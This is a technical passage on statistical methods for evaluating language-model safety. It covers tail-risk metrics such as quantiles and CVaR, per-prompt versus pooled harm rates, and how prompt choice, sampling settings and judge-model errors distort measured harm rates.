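This quantile is called value at risk (VaR) in finance. $Q(1-\delta)\le 0$ exactly when at most a share $\delta$ of completions are unsafe, which links costs to the tolerances of the previous section. For the costs of a single prompt, this condition is the tolerant constraint $p(x)\le\delta$. Method A's 95% quantile is above zero and Method B's is below, so only Method B keeps its unsafe share within 5%.

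A quantile ignores the size of the costs beyond it. If 96 of 100 completions cost −5, the 95% quantile is −5 whether the other four cost +1 or +20. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the tail instead:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\frac{1}{1-q}\int_q^1 Q(u)\,du=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\right]}{1-q}\right\}$$

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) applies the second form to image generators and notes that the best $\eta$ is the $q$-quantile. The expectation in that form is the mean rectified cost with a threshold of $\eta$ instead of zero. Setting $\eta=0$ shows that CVaR cannot exceed the mean rectified cost divided by $1-q$. For Method A at 95%, this upper bound is 4.7, close to the actual value of 4.5.

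With 100 completions, the 95% CVaR is the average of the five highest costs. In the example above, it is 15 if the four unsafe completions cost +20 each and −0.2 if they cost +1 each. CVaR therefore reflects severity, but a safe completion in the tail can still offset unsafe ones, as when one at −5 outweighs four at +1. A CVaR of zero or less guarantees that at most a share $1-q$ of completions are unsafe, because CVaR is never lower than the quantile. CVaR ignores costs below the quantile.

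Papers use opposite conventions for the CVaR level. In Liang and Yu, a level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of outcomes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work with rewards, where low values are bad, and their level is the share of outcomes in the tail, so 0.05 refers to the worst 5% and 1 gives the ordinary average. A "CVaR at 0.9" could therefore cover the worst 10% of outcomes or the worst 90%.

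Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, treat mean cost, quantiles and CVaR as weighted averages of the quantiles, $\int_0^1 w(u)\,Q(u)\,du$. Equal weights give the mean, and CVaR spreads all its weight evenly over the quantiles above $q$. Their list also includes a "power" weighting, $(1+\lambda)u^{\lambda}$. With $\lambda=k-1$, this is the expected highest of $k$ draws from a distribution:

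$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C_1,\dots,C_k)\right]=\int_0^1 k\,u^{k-1}\,Q(u)\,du$$

On a single prompt, the worst-of-$k$ cost at $k=10$ is a milder tail measure than the 95% CVaR, because it puts about 40% of its weight on the highest 5% of costs, while the CVaR puts all of its weight there. With only ten completions per prompt, an evaluator gets the same estimate for both measures. The worst 5% of ten completions is half a completion, so the best available estimate of the CVaR is the highest cost. For normal costs, this estimate understates the true 95% CVaR by about half a standard deviation on average.

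Mean and tail metrics can also rank real models differently. Chittepu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with Safe RLHF and with several versions of their own method, RAD, which constrains the whole cost distribution. On average over three training runs, the RAD version weighted towards CVaR had a higher mean cost than the Safe RLHF model but a lower CVaR, so a comparison on mean cost alone would have favoured Safe RLHF. The cost model classified 97% of the RAD version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. These results are less surprising given that the researchers trained this RAD version to reduce its tail and used the same cost model for training and evaluation.

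### When one distribution is lower throughout

Choosing a quantile or a tail means deciding which costs matter most. An evaluator can avoid the decision when every quantile of the new model's costs is at or below the reference model's:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for all } q$$

This is first-order stochastic dominance. In the standard terminology the larger variable dominates, so with costs the safer model is the dominated one. Equivalently, for every threshold $t$, the new model produces costs above $t$ no more often than the reference. At $t=0$, this means its unsafe share is no higher. Its mean cost, mean rectified cost and CVaR can't be higher either, nor can any weighted average of its cost quantiles with nonnegative weights.

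Often neither model meets the condition. The quantiles of Methods A and B cross at about the 79th percentile, where both have a cost of −5.6. Method A's are lower before that point and Method B's are lower after it. Chittepu and colleagues measure such cases by the area between the two quantile curves, counted separately for each direction:

$$\int_0^1\max\left(Q_B(q)-Q_A(q),\,0\right)dq\approx 4.6,\qquad \int_0^1\max\left(Q_A(q)-Q_B(q),\,0\right)dq\approx 0.6$$

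The difference between the areas, 4.0, is the difference in mean cost. All of Method A's advantage lies below the 79th percentile, where both methods' costs are under −5.6 and therefore safe. Method B is better at every percentile where either method produces unsafe completions. Reporting the two areas, or preferably plotting the two curves, shows both advantages, which partly cancel in the difference in means.

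### Pooled costs and prompts that get worse

Chittepu and colleagues draw a prompt, then a completion, and treat the resulting costs as one distribution, so their quantiles are taken over costs pooled across prompts. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR within each prompt and then average over prompts. One could also give each prompt a single score, such as its mean cost, and take the CVaR across prompts.

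For example, harm across 20 prompts could be concentrated or spread out. If it is concentrated, one prompt always gets a harm score of +10 and the other 19 always get −10. If it is spread out, every prompt gets +10 with a probability of 5% and −10 otherwise.

| Metric | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of pooled costs | −9 | −9 |
| 95% CVaR of pooled costs | +10 | +10 |
| 95% CVaR within each prompt, then averaged | −9 | +10 |
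| Mean cost of each prompt, then 95% CVaR across prompts | +10 | −9 |

Pooled metrics can't distinguish the two patterns. Averaging the within-prompt CVaRs detects harm that repeated sampling would bring out, but 19 safe prompts can offset one that always fails. Taking CVaR across prompts detects the failing prompt but misses the occasional failures. The pooled CVaR is never lower than either of these, so it serves as a cautious upper limit. *SHARP* (2026), an evaluation of social harms such as bias, reports a 95% CVaR across prompts and finds that models with similar average risk can differ widely in the tail.

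Pooling can also hide a prompt that got worse. Suppose the reference model's harm scores on two prompts are 0 and 5, and the new model's are 4 and −1, so the first prompt has gone from safe to unsafe. Sorted from low to high, the pooled scores change from (0, 5) to (−1, 4), so every quantile improves by one point. The mean also falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the rectified mean falls from 2.5 to 2.

This is a fair exchange for someone who cares only about the overall amount of harm, because one prompt became unsafe while another became safe. It is a poor exchange if the first prompt is an ordinary medical question and the second is an unusual jailbreak. If the new model's quantiles are no higher on any prompt, the pooled quantiles are no higher either, because the pooled share of completions above any threshold is the average of the shares for each prompt. But the two-prompt example shows that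 quantiles can rise on one prompt even when the pooled quantiles don't.

Evaluators should therefore group costs by prompt and record at least each prompt's unsafe share, mean rectified cost and worst-of-k cost. They can then plot each prompt as a point, with the reference model's worst-of-k cost on the horizontal axis and the new model's on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal are prompts on which the new model did worse. Lines at zero on both axes divide the plot into four regions, with newly unsafe prompts at the upper left and newly safe ones at the lower right. Evaluators should report both counts, because the difference between them could be zero even if many prompts changed.

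Dai and colleagues plot reward against cost in a separate panel for each model. All the models answered the same prompts, but a reader can't follow a prompt from one panel to the next. Chittepu and colleagues come closer to a paired comparison. To compare helpfulness, they sort prompts into four groups by whether both models, only the first, only the second, or neither gave a safe response.

Some prompts will cross zero by chance, especially when $k$ is small. An evaluator can estimate how many by sampling the reference model a second time and plotting its two sets of results against each other. Only movement beyond that baseline is evidence of a difference between the models.

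### What a difference in cost means

All these metrics except the unsafe share take the size of a cost at face value. The cost model learns its scale from human comparisons and safety labels. For each pair of completions to a prompt, with $y_w$ the one that annotators ranked as more harmful, Dai and colleagues minimize

$$-\log\sigma\left(C_w-C_l\right)-\log\sigma\left(s_w C_w\right)-\log\sigma\left(s_l C_l\right)$$

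Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $C_w$ and $C_l$ are the costs of the more and less harmful completions, and each $s$ is +1 for an unsafe label and −1 for a safe one. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a dataset for training such models, and its loss combines comparisons and labels in the same way.

The comparison term uses only differences between completions to the same prompt, so on its own it would allow each prompt a different zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for reward models. Only the labels tie prompts to a common zero, and they record whether a completion is unsafe, not how harmful it is. The loss also never compares answers to different prompts, so a cost of +10 for an insult and +10 for a poison recipe need not mean equal harm. The top 5% of pooled costs may contain the completions that the cost model most confidently classifies as unsafe rather than the most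 dangerous ones.

Far below zero, the predicted chance of harm barely changes, so the difference between −10 and −20 comes from the comparisons. If annotators rank five harmless answers, a cost model can match both the ranking and the labels only by spreading the answers out below zero, for example at −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10. For two answers that are two points apart, the model predicts that annotators would rank the higher-scoring answer as more harmful about 88% of the time. The gap doesn't measure how much harm either answer would do, which may be none.

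Metrics that average costs can therefore rank methods differently when the scale changes. Under the sigmoid conversion, the average predicted chance of harm is about 7.2% for Method A and 1.2% for Method B, which reverses their order on mean cost. A conversion that keeps costs in the same order does not change comparisons of a single quantile, or of whole distributions by stochastic dominance. The unsafe share also stays the same if zero remains the dividing line.

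The order itself is uncertain. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on all three rounds of data ranked 70.44% of test pairs correctly, where guessing would get about 50%. A score can still be a good training signal even if it is not a good measure of harm. When the researchers replaced the cost with the output of a plain safety classifier, training improved harmlessness much less.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that comparisons can even push the costs of safe completions above zero, because $k$ completions to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. The paper constructs an example with five completions in which a safe one ends up with a positive cost. The loss above weakens this argument because it includes two label terms for every comparison, so comparisons don't outnumber label terms. Costs such as −2 to −10 also satisfy both the comparisons and the labels.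 The two conflict only under a further condition, such as inconsistent rankings or a limit on how far apart the costs can be.

The paper's test on 1,000 prompts from its own dataset gives stronger evidence. The original Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. The paper's new cost model marked 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed that 714 of those were safe. The original cost model therefore rejected at least 620 responses that people considered safe. The paper attributes this to the original cost model's sensitivity to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which also appear in refusals. But a rejection rate above 90% could also mean that zero is the wrong safety threshold for these prompts.

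A misplaced zero shifts every cost by the same amount. This leaves the difference between two mean costs unchanged, but it alters unsafe shares and rectified costs and can reverse a ranking based on them. If people would draw the line at −8 instead of 0, the unsafe shares would be 31% for Method A and 50% for Method B, so Method A would look safer instead of Method B. The order changes at −5.6, where the quantile curves cross. Plotting the share of completions above each threshold shows how far the line could move before the ranking changed.

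## Choosing prompts, sampling responses and judging them

The formulas so far assume that $p(x)$ and the costs are known. An evaluator has to estimate them by choosing prompts, sampling completions and judging the results. Each step can change the aggregate rate and the per-prompt figures by different amounts.

### The prompt set

The aggregate harmful rate is an average over a distribution of prompts, $D$, that the evaluator picks. Safety benchmarks typically consist of harmful requests, which may be a small part of ordinary use. If one user prompt in 1,000 is such a request and the model answers 5% of them harmfully, these requests lead to one unsafe completion per 20,000 user prompts, compared with one in 20 on a benchmark made up only of such requests.

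The benchmarks are also small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the usual size at 100 to 500 harmful prompts and cite studies that used 40 or 50. If a model answers 75 of 150 prompts harmfully, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. The any-of-k rate is also a share of prompts, so a small prompt set limits its precision no matter how many completions the evaluator samples.

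Some researchers keep only the harder prompts. This biases a comparison if "harder" means that the reference model happened to fail on them once. Model B from the earlier example fails 1% of the time on every prompt. If an evaluator collects the prompts on which B failed and samples B on them again, B will fail on about 1% of them. A new model identical to B would therefore seem to have fixed about 99% of the failures. Drawing fresh completions from both models after choosing the prompts avoids the problem.

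Training data can bias the comparison too. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained on prompts from one dataset looks more robust when tested on the same dataset or a similar one. A comparison of training methods should therefore use test prompts that are new to every model.

### Duplicates and paraphrases

Beyer and colleagues also criticize common prompt sets, including the widely used AdvBench, for their repetitive structure. Suppose a set of 100 prompts contains ten near-copies of one request and 90 other requests, and the model always fails on the repeated request and never on the others. The aggregate rate and any-of-k rate are both 10%. With only one copy, both would be 1.1%, while the highest $p(x)$ would still be 100%. Near-copies also make the results look more precise than they are, because ten copies provide little more information about $D$ than one does.

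Paraphrases need different treatment because the wording can change $p(x)$, by a factor of more than 2,000 in the example from Angell and colleagues. An evaluator can test several wordings of each request, average the results for each request, and then average across requests so that each request counts equally. The highest $p(x)$ tends to rise as wordings are added, so comparing models on it is fair only if they all answer the same wordings.

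### Decoding settings

Decoding settings determine how a model's token probabilities are turned into text. Most research on resistance to jailbreaks uses greedy decoding, according to Beyer and colleagues, although chat services usually sample. Greedy decoding can therefore miss harm that users would see, as it did in Angell and colleagues' tests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a prompt whose greedy completion was safe but which yielded three harmful completions in a batch of 16 samples. If the true harm probability were 3/16, a new batch of 16 would contain at least one harmful completion about 96% of the time. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks and found that the any-of-k rate rose with temperature and top-p.

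In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the sequence of random draws), for 70,080 responses in all. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Among the five responses at each temperature, the average share of prompts with mixed labels rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

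The 7.8% is surprising because a model at temperature 0 should give the same text every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so across all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 17.6%. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic cause the variation. The judge also caused some of the mixed labels, because it occasionally labelled identical responses differently.

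To describe a deployed model, an evaluator should use its deployment sampling settings. When an evaluator compares training methods, the resulting models may differ in how varied their responses are even at the same temperature, because training can concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer tokens. Testing at two or three temperatures shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on the temperature chosen.

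A length limit can also hide harm, since a response may begin with a warning and become dangerous later. Beyer and colleagues favour judging the whole response, up to where the model ends it. Larsen cut responses off at 512 tokens.

### The number of completions

To find out how many responses a reliable verdict needs, Larsen took the 20 responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each prompt and used the most common label as the reference. A single response matched it 92.5% of the time, so a one-response test would misclassify about 7.5% of prompts (7.6% in the paper's first version). The majority label of three responses matched 95.1% of the time, and that of ten matched 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, but the agreement they achieve depends on the temperature:

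| Temperature | Agreement from one response | Agreement from three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

The reference here is the majority label of the five responses at each temperature. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the one or three responses compared with the reference are among those five.

The majority verdict on three sampled responses can correctly describe a model's usual behaviour on a prompt and still miss rare harm. If each response has a 5% chance of being harmful, the majority will be safe 99.3% of the time, but the three will include a harmful response only 14.3% of the time. If the chance of harm is 1%, that 14.3% falls to 3%.

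When a model responds unsafely to a prompt less than half the time, sampling more responses makes an unsafe majority even less likely, so a majority vote over responses discards the failures that the any-of-k rate counts. Voting makes more sense when several judges assess the same response.

In Larsen's data, at least one response complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. Among these, the median expected number of attempts before a compliant response was two, so some users could easily get past a refusal by trying again. But a prompt with a 1% chance of compliance would produce no compliant answer in 20 responses about 82% of the time, so this median leaves out most of the rare cases.

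Once an evaluator has $m$ completions for a prompt, $c$ of them unsafe, the any-of-k estimate for any $k$ up to $m$ is

$$\widehat{u}_k=1-\binom{m-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

This is the chance that $k$ of the $m$ completions, picked at random without replacement, include an unsafe one. Averaging it over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of $U_k$ if the completions are independent. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, applies the formula to four runs per task. Substituting $c/m$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ is simpler, but the result is too low on average for $k$ above 1. With one unsafe completion in four, the exact formula gives an any-of-2 rate of 50%, while the simpler one gives 43.75%. *V³AST-Bench* also warns that four identical outcomes don't prove that an agent is always safe or always fails. An agent that fails 20% of the time would pass all four runs 41% of the time.

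For the aggregate rate, extra prompts are usually worth more than extra completions. If an evaluator draws $n$ prompts independently from $D$ and samples $k$ completions for each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{H})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{nk}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $k$ grows. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 1,000 completions to test a model that, like Model A, always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points with ten completions for each of 100 prompts, but 0.4 points with one completion for each of 1,000. For Model B it is 0.3 points either way. With one completion per prompt, however, the evaluator can't distinguish A's pattern from B's, so measuring per-prompt safety means giving up some precision in the aggregate.

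### What counts as unsafe

The definition of an unsafe completion affects every metric. Broadwater counts every response that is not both safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish. Higher temperatures tend to produce more gibberish, so this definition can make a model look less safe even if it provides no more dangerous information. In Larsen's study, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels when responses were sorted into three categories. That share fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

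A safety criterion can also measure something other than safety. *ShellBench* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday tasks, and one of its safety criteria requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. Agents failed it in 79.5% of submissions, but an answer that never mentions the pickup also fails, so the figure partly measures whether answers are complete.

A judge model may not apply the definition of safety in its instructions, even when that definition is clear. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition that differed from their existing notion of safety. An evaluator should check the verdicts on borderline examples to see whether the judge is applying the written definition.

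### How judge errors accumulate

A judge can flag a safe completion or miss an unsafe one. Let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the share of safe completions that it flags, and $s$ its sensitivity, the share of unsafe completions that it flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between true and judged rates for correct answers. For harm it becomes

$$H_{\text{judged}}=sH+f(1-H)$$

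With $s=90\%$ and $f=0.5\%$, a true rate of 0.1% appears as 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, and a true rate of 20% appears as 18.4%. The judge overstates harm for very safe models and understates it for less safe ones.

False positives affect the any-of-k rate much more, because every extra completion gives the judge another chance to make one. If the errors are independent, a model that never produces anything harmful still gets an any-of-k rate of

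$$1-(1-f)^k$$

| False-positive rate | Any-of-1 | Any-of-10 | Any-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the harmless model's aggregate rate would stay at 0.5% however many completions the evaluator sampled.

Real errors are partly systematic. If the judge always flagged safe responses to 0.5% of prompts and never made a mistake on the others, the false any-of-$k$ rate would be 0.5% at every $k$. The bounds from the discussion of concentrated harm apply here, so the false any-of-100 rate lies between 0.5% and 39.4%. Some of the error is random, though. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge Larsen used to compare all four models, gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses. Larsen thinks running it at a temperature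 of 1 contributed. A temperature of 0 would remove much of this noise but leave the systematic errors.

A judge's failure to flag unsafe completions affects the any-of-k rate less on prompts where the model fails often. If all ten completions for a prompt are unsafe and the judge independently misses each with 20% probability, it will almost certainly flag at least one. Where harm is rare, there may be only one unsafe completion, and if the judge misses it, the prompt looks safe.

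Each flag is also less likely to be correct when harm is rare. With the same judge ($s=90\%$, $f=0.5\%$), about 95% of flags are correct on a prompt with a 10% harm probability, but only 15% are correct when the probability is 0.1%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. When a model needed more attempts to produce an answer that the automatic checker accepted, human experts more often found that answer wrong.

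Sampling more responses can widen disagreement between judges, as it did in the repeated-request experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. With one response to each of the 50 plain requests, the phrase search, the language-model judge and a fine-tuned classifier all gave a harmful rate of 0%. With 100 responses to each request, the rate was 100% with the phrase search, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the language-model judge.

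A small error rate in the phrase search could produce most of the 100% figure. If the search wrongly flagged 3% of harmless completions, it would have about a 22% chance of flagging none of 50 single responses, but it would flag about 95% of requests after 100 responses each. The researchers did find incoherent answers that contained no refusal phrase. From their own informal reading, they estimated that about 42% of requests got a genuinely harmful answer, which is close to the language-model judge's figure. However, the judge may have missed some harm because it rated only the answer that the fine-tuned scorer had selected.

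### Checking the judge

The safeguard that takes the least work is to judge flagged completions again. Suppose a second judge wrongly confirms 5% of the first judge's false flags. The combined false-positive rate then drops from 0.5% to 0.025%, and the harmless model's any-of-100 rate from 39.4% to 2.5%. The second judge will also reject some correct flags. If each judge independently catches 90% of unsafe completions, together they confirm 81%. Using the same model again removes only its random errors, so a different model or a person makes a better second judge.

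When harm is rare, people can often check every completion the judge flags. They also need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones, because checking only flagged completions can't show what the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic checks on customer-service agents, includes a case where the judge flagged nothing. Without human labels, no statistical correction can recover the true rate from such a result.

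If the judge does flag something, the evaluator can measure its errors on completions that people have labelled and then correct the rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Solving the equation for the judged rate gives

$$\widehat{H}=\frac{H_{\text{judged}}-f}{s-f}$$

With $s=90\%$ and $f=0.5\%$, a judged rate of 1.4% corresponds to a true rate of about 1%. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval includes the uncertainty in $s$ and $f$ as well as in the judged rate. Their variance formula weights the uncertainty in $f$ by $(1-H)^2$ and the uncertainty in $s$ by $H^2$. For a model that is rarely unsafe, the weight on $f$ is much larger, so the evaluator should devote most of the labelling effort to safe completions.

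This formula corrects an aggregate rate. For the any-of-$k$ rate, an evaluator can collect $k$ known safe completions to each of many prompts and run the judge on them. The fraction of prompts with at least one flag is the false any-of-$k$ rate, which accounts for any tendency of the judge's errors to recur on the same prompt. Suitable completions include refusals that people have checked and ordinary answers to harmless questions.

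Beyer and colleagues propose that researchers who introduce a new attack or defence check about 100 examples by hand. That is enough to expose a badly broken judge. But even if a judge flags none of 100 safe completions, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, which would give a harmless model an any-of-10 rate of 26%. For metrics based on many samples, the judge therefore needs to be checked on a much larger set of safe text.

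### When the judge changes the ranking

A judge may still rank models correctly if it makes the same errors on all of them. Safety training can make those errors differ, because it changes how a model writes and judges respond to style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of responses could increase a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their choice of the safer source by up to 98%. Combining several judges into a jury reduced the effect but did not remove it. A training method that mainly taught a model to apologize could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

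Judges are also more likely to make large errors when completions differ from those used to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 human-labelled responses and found that their accuracy fell to near chance under such conditions. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million completions. The gap between the two judges' harmful rates varied by up to 24% across four models, even though all four derived from the same base model, Mistral 7B. Constrained training methods usually start from a shared base model too, so the evaluator should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each trained model.

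Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change the results. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. Half asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and half asked for an overall verdict. Half also gave the judge an expert persona. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, applied all 12 prompts to responses from six models, including itself. Each model had answered each of 400 HarmBench requests once, at temperature 0.

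DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from rewording, not from the persona or the claim-by-claim procedure. Rewording alone shifted DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points.

The rankings were more stable than the rates. Zhang measured their agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean was 0.89, so two judge prompts disagreed on slightly less than one of the 15 pairs on average. DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest.

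The disagreements mostly involved models with similar harmful rates. One judge prompt gave GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 rates of 7.9% and 5.8%, while another gave them 15.0% and 16.8%. Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, and in 83.6% of the resamples at least two of the 12 judge prompts put these two models in opposite orders. Two prompts picked at random would disagree less often. Two training methods applied to the same base model may well produce rates this close, and the choice of judge prompt could then determine which one appears safer.

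Copyright requests caused much of the variation across judge prompts. They made up a quarter of the set, and their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for every other category. Larsen also found that copyright requests were among those on which models alternated most between refusing and complying. Reporting copyright separately can prevent one disputed category from dominating both the aggregate rate and the any-of-k rate.

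Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which judge prompt is most accurate. With only one response per request, it also can't show how the judge prompt's wording affects the any-of-k rate. If stricter wording adds false positives, their effect on that rate should grow with $k$. An evaluator can test this by applying several judge prompts to the same saved completions and plotting an any-of-k curve for each.

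## Estimating rare harm on a single prompt

A model that answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 tries will pass almost any ordinary test on that prompt. Ten completions would all be safe 99.9% of the time, and even 1,000 completions would all be safe 90% of the time. Yet if users send the prompt 50,000 times, they can expect about five harmful answers. To measure a probability this low, an evaluator needs either a great many completions or a way to learn more from each one.

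### Failures that a few completions miss

Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that such prompts are common for small open models. In their 10,000-sample test, described earlier, 74.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B produced a harmful answer, far more than under greedy decoding.

Some of the increase may come from decoding, because the researchers drew the 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. But the temperature stayed the same, so decoding can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B swapped ranks after about 1,000 samples. The swap means their tolerance curves cross. Qwen2.5-7B probably has more requests on which harm appears within a few hundred tries, and Llama-3.1-8B more on which it takes thousands.

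False flags from the judge may also be a cause, but Olmo's result limits their possible effect. If the judge wrongly flagged answers at random and at the same rate for every model, that rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would push Olmo's result above 17.9%. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B would still have given a truly harmful answer to at least 68% of the requests. This limit would not hold if the judge erred more often on Llama's style of answer than on Olmo's.

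*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports a larger comparison with fixed decoding settings. It used all 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark whose risk categories come from regulations and company policies. Two small open models answered each prompt five times in one run and 150 times in a separate run, both at a temperature of 0.2.

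| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of completions, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe share of completions, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with any unsafe completion, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with any unsafe completion, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Increasing the number of completions per prompt from 5 to 150 barely changed the aggregate rate, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five completions per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the aggregate rate on this benchmark, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen failed at least once in 150 tries.

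Broadwater's repeated-sampling study makes a similar case with less convincing numbers. The conference paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports the same method, the same four models and the same calibration results as a longer version, so the two are a single piece of evidence. The conference paper gives the number of prompts as about 225, but the longer version gives 90, which fits the design of five prompts in each of 18 risk categories.

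The longer version mainly compares Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B. With three completions per prompt at temperature 0, they scored 0.978 and 0.989 on a scale where 1 is safest. With 100 completions per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples hid a large difference in reliability.

The number of samples can't explain the gap, because an average rate has the same expected value with three completions per prompt as with 100. The scale gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for failing to refuse clearly, and 0 for harmful or incoherent text. Scoring the 100-sample verdicts this way gives Gemma about 0.88 instead of 0.978. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap in 270 completions, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

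Most of Gemma's failures were answers that did not clearly refuse, while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. If only harmful text counts as failure, the failure rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. The study's firmer result is that repeated sampling lowered the share of prompts with no observed failure for all four models.

### What the counts can show

With $c$ unsafe completions among $m$, the unbiased any-of-k estimate from the previous section is $1-\binom{m-c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. For one unsafe completion among 50, the estimated any-of-10 rate is

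$$1-\binom{49}{10}\bigg/\binom{50}{10}=\frac{10}{50}=20\%$$

since a random ten of the 50 include the unsafe one with a probability of 10/50.

This estimate is very noisy for a single prompt. If the true harm probability is 2%, the true any-of-10 rate is 18.3%. But a sample of 50 completions will contain no unsafe ones 36% of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and two unsafe ones 19% of the time, giving an estimate of 36%. Averaging over hundreds of prompts mostly cancels these errors, but a list of the worst prompts will include some that rank high only because their samples happened to contain more unsafe completions than expected.

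No unbiased estimate of the any-of-k probability, $1-(1-p(x))^k$, exists when $k$ is larger than $m$. This probability is a polynomial in $p(x)$ of degree $k$, while the expected value of anything calculated from $m$ independent verdicts is a polynomial of degree at most $m$. Estimating an any-of-1,000 rate from 50 completions therefore requires an assumption about how harm probabilities are distributed, which the data can't fully test.

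When none of the $m$ completions is unsafe, the estimate is zero for every $k$. The evaluator can still put an upper limit on $p(x)$ by asking how high it could be before a clean result became surprising. All $m$ completions are safe with probability $(1-p(x))^m$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

After 100 safe completions, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p(x)$ is 2.95%. If $p(x)$ were that high, the chance of at least one unsafe completion in the next 100 would be 95%. In general, $m$ safe completions cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a harm probability that would give the next $m$ a 95% chance of including an unsafe one.

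The formula can also be solved for the number of completions needed to show that a prompt meets a tolerance. If every completion is safe, the evaluator needs 299 of them for a tolerance of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Many acceptable models would fail this test. A model whose harm probability is half the tolerance would pass without an unsafe completion only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the tolerance 74% of the time. Allowing one unsafe completion would let more acceptable models pass, but it raises the number of completions needed for a 0.1% tolerance to about 4,740.

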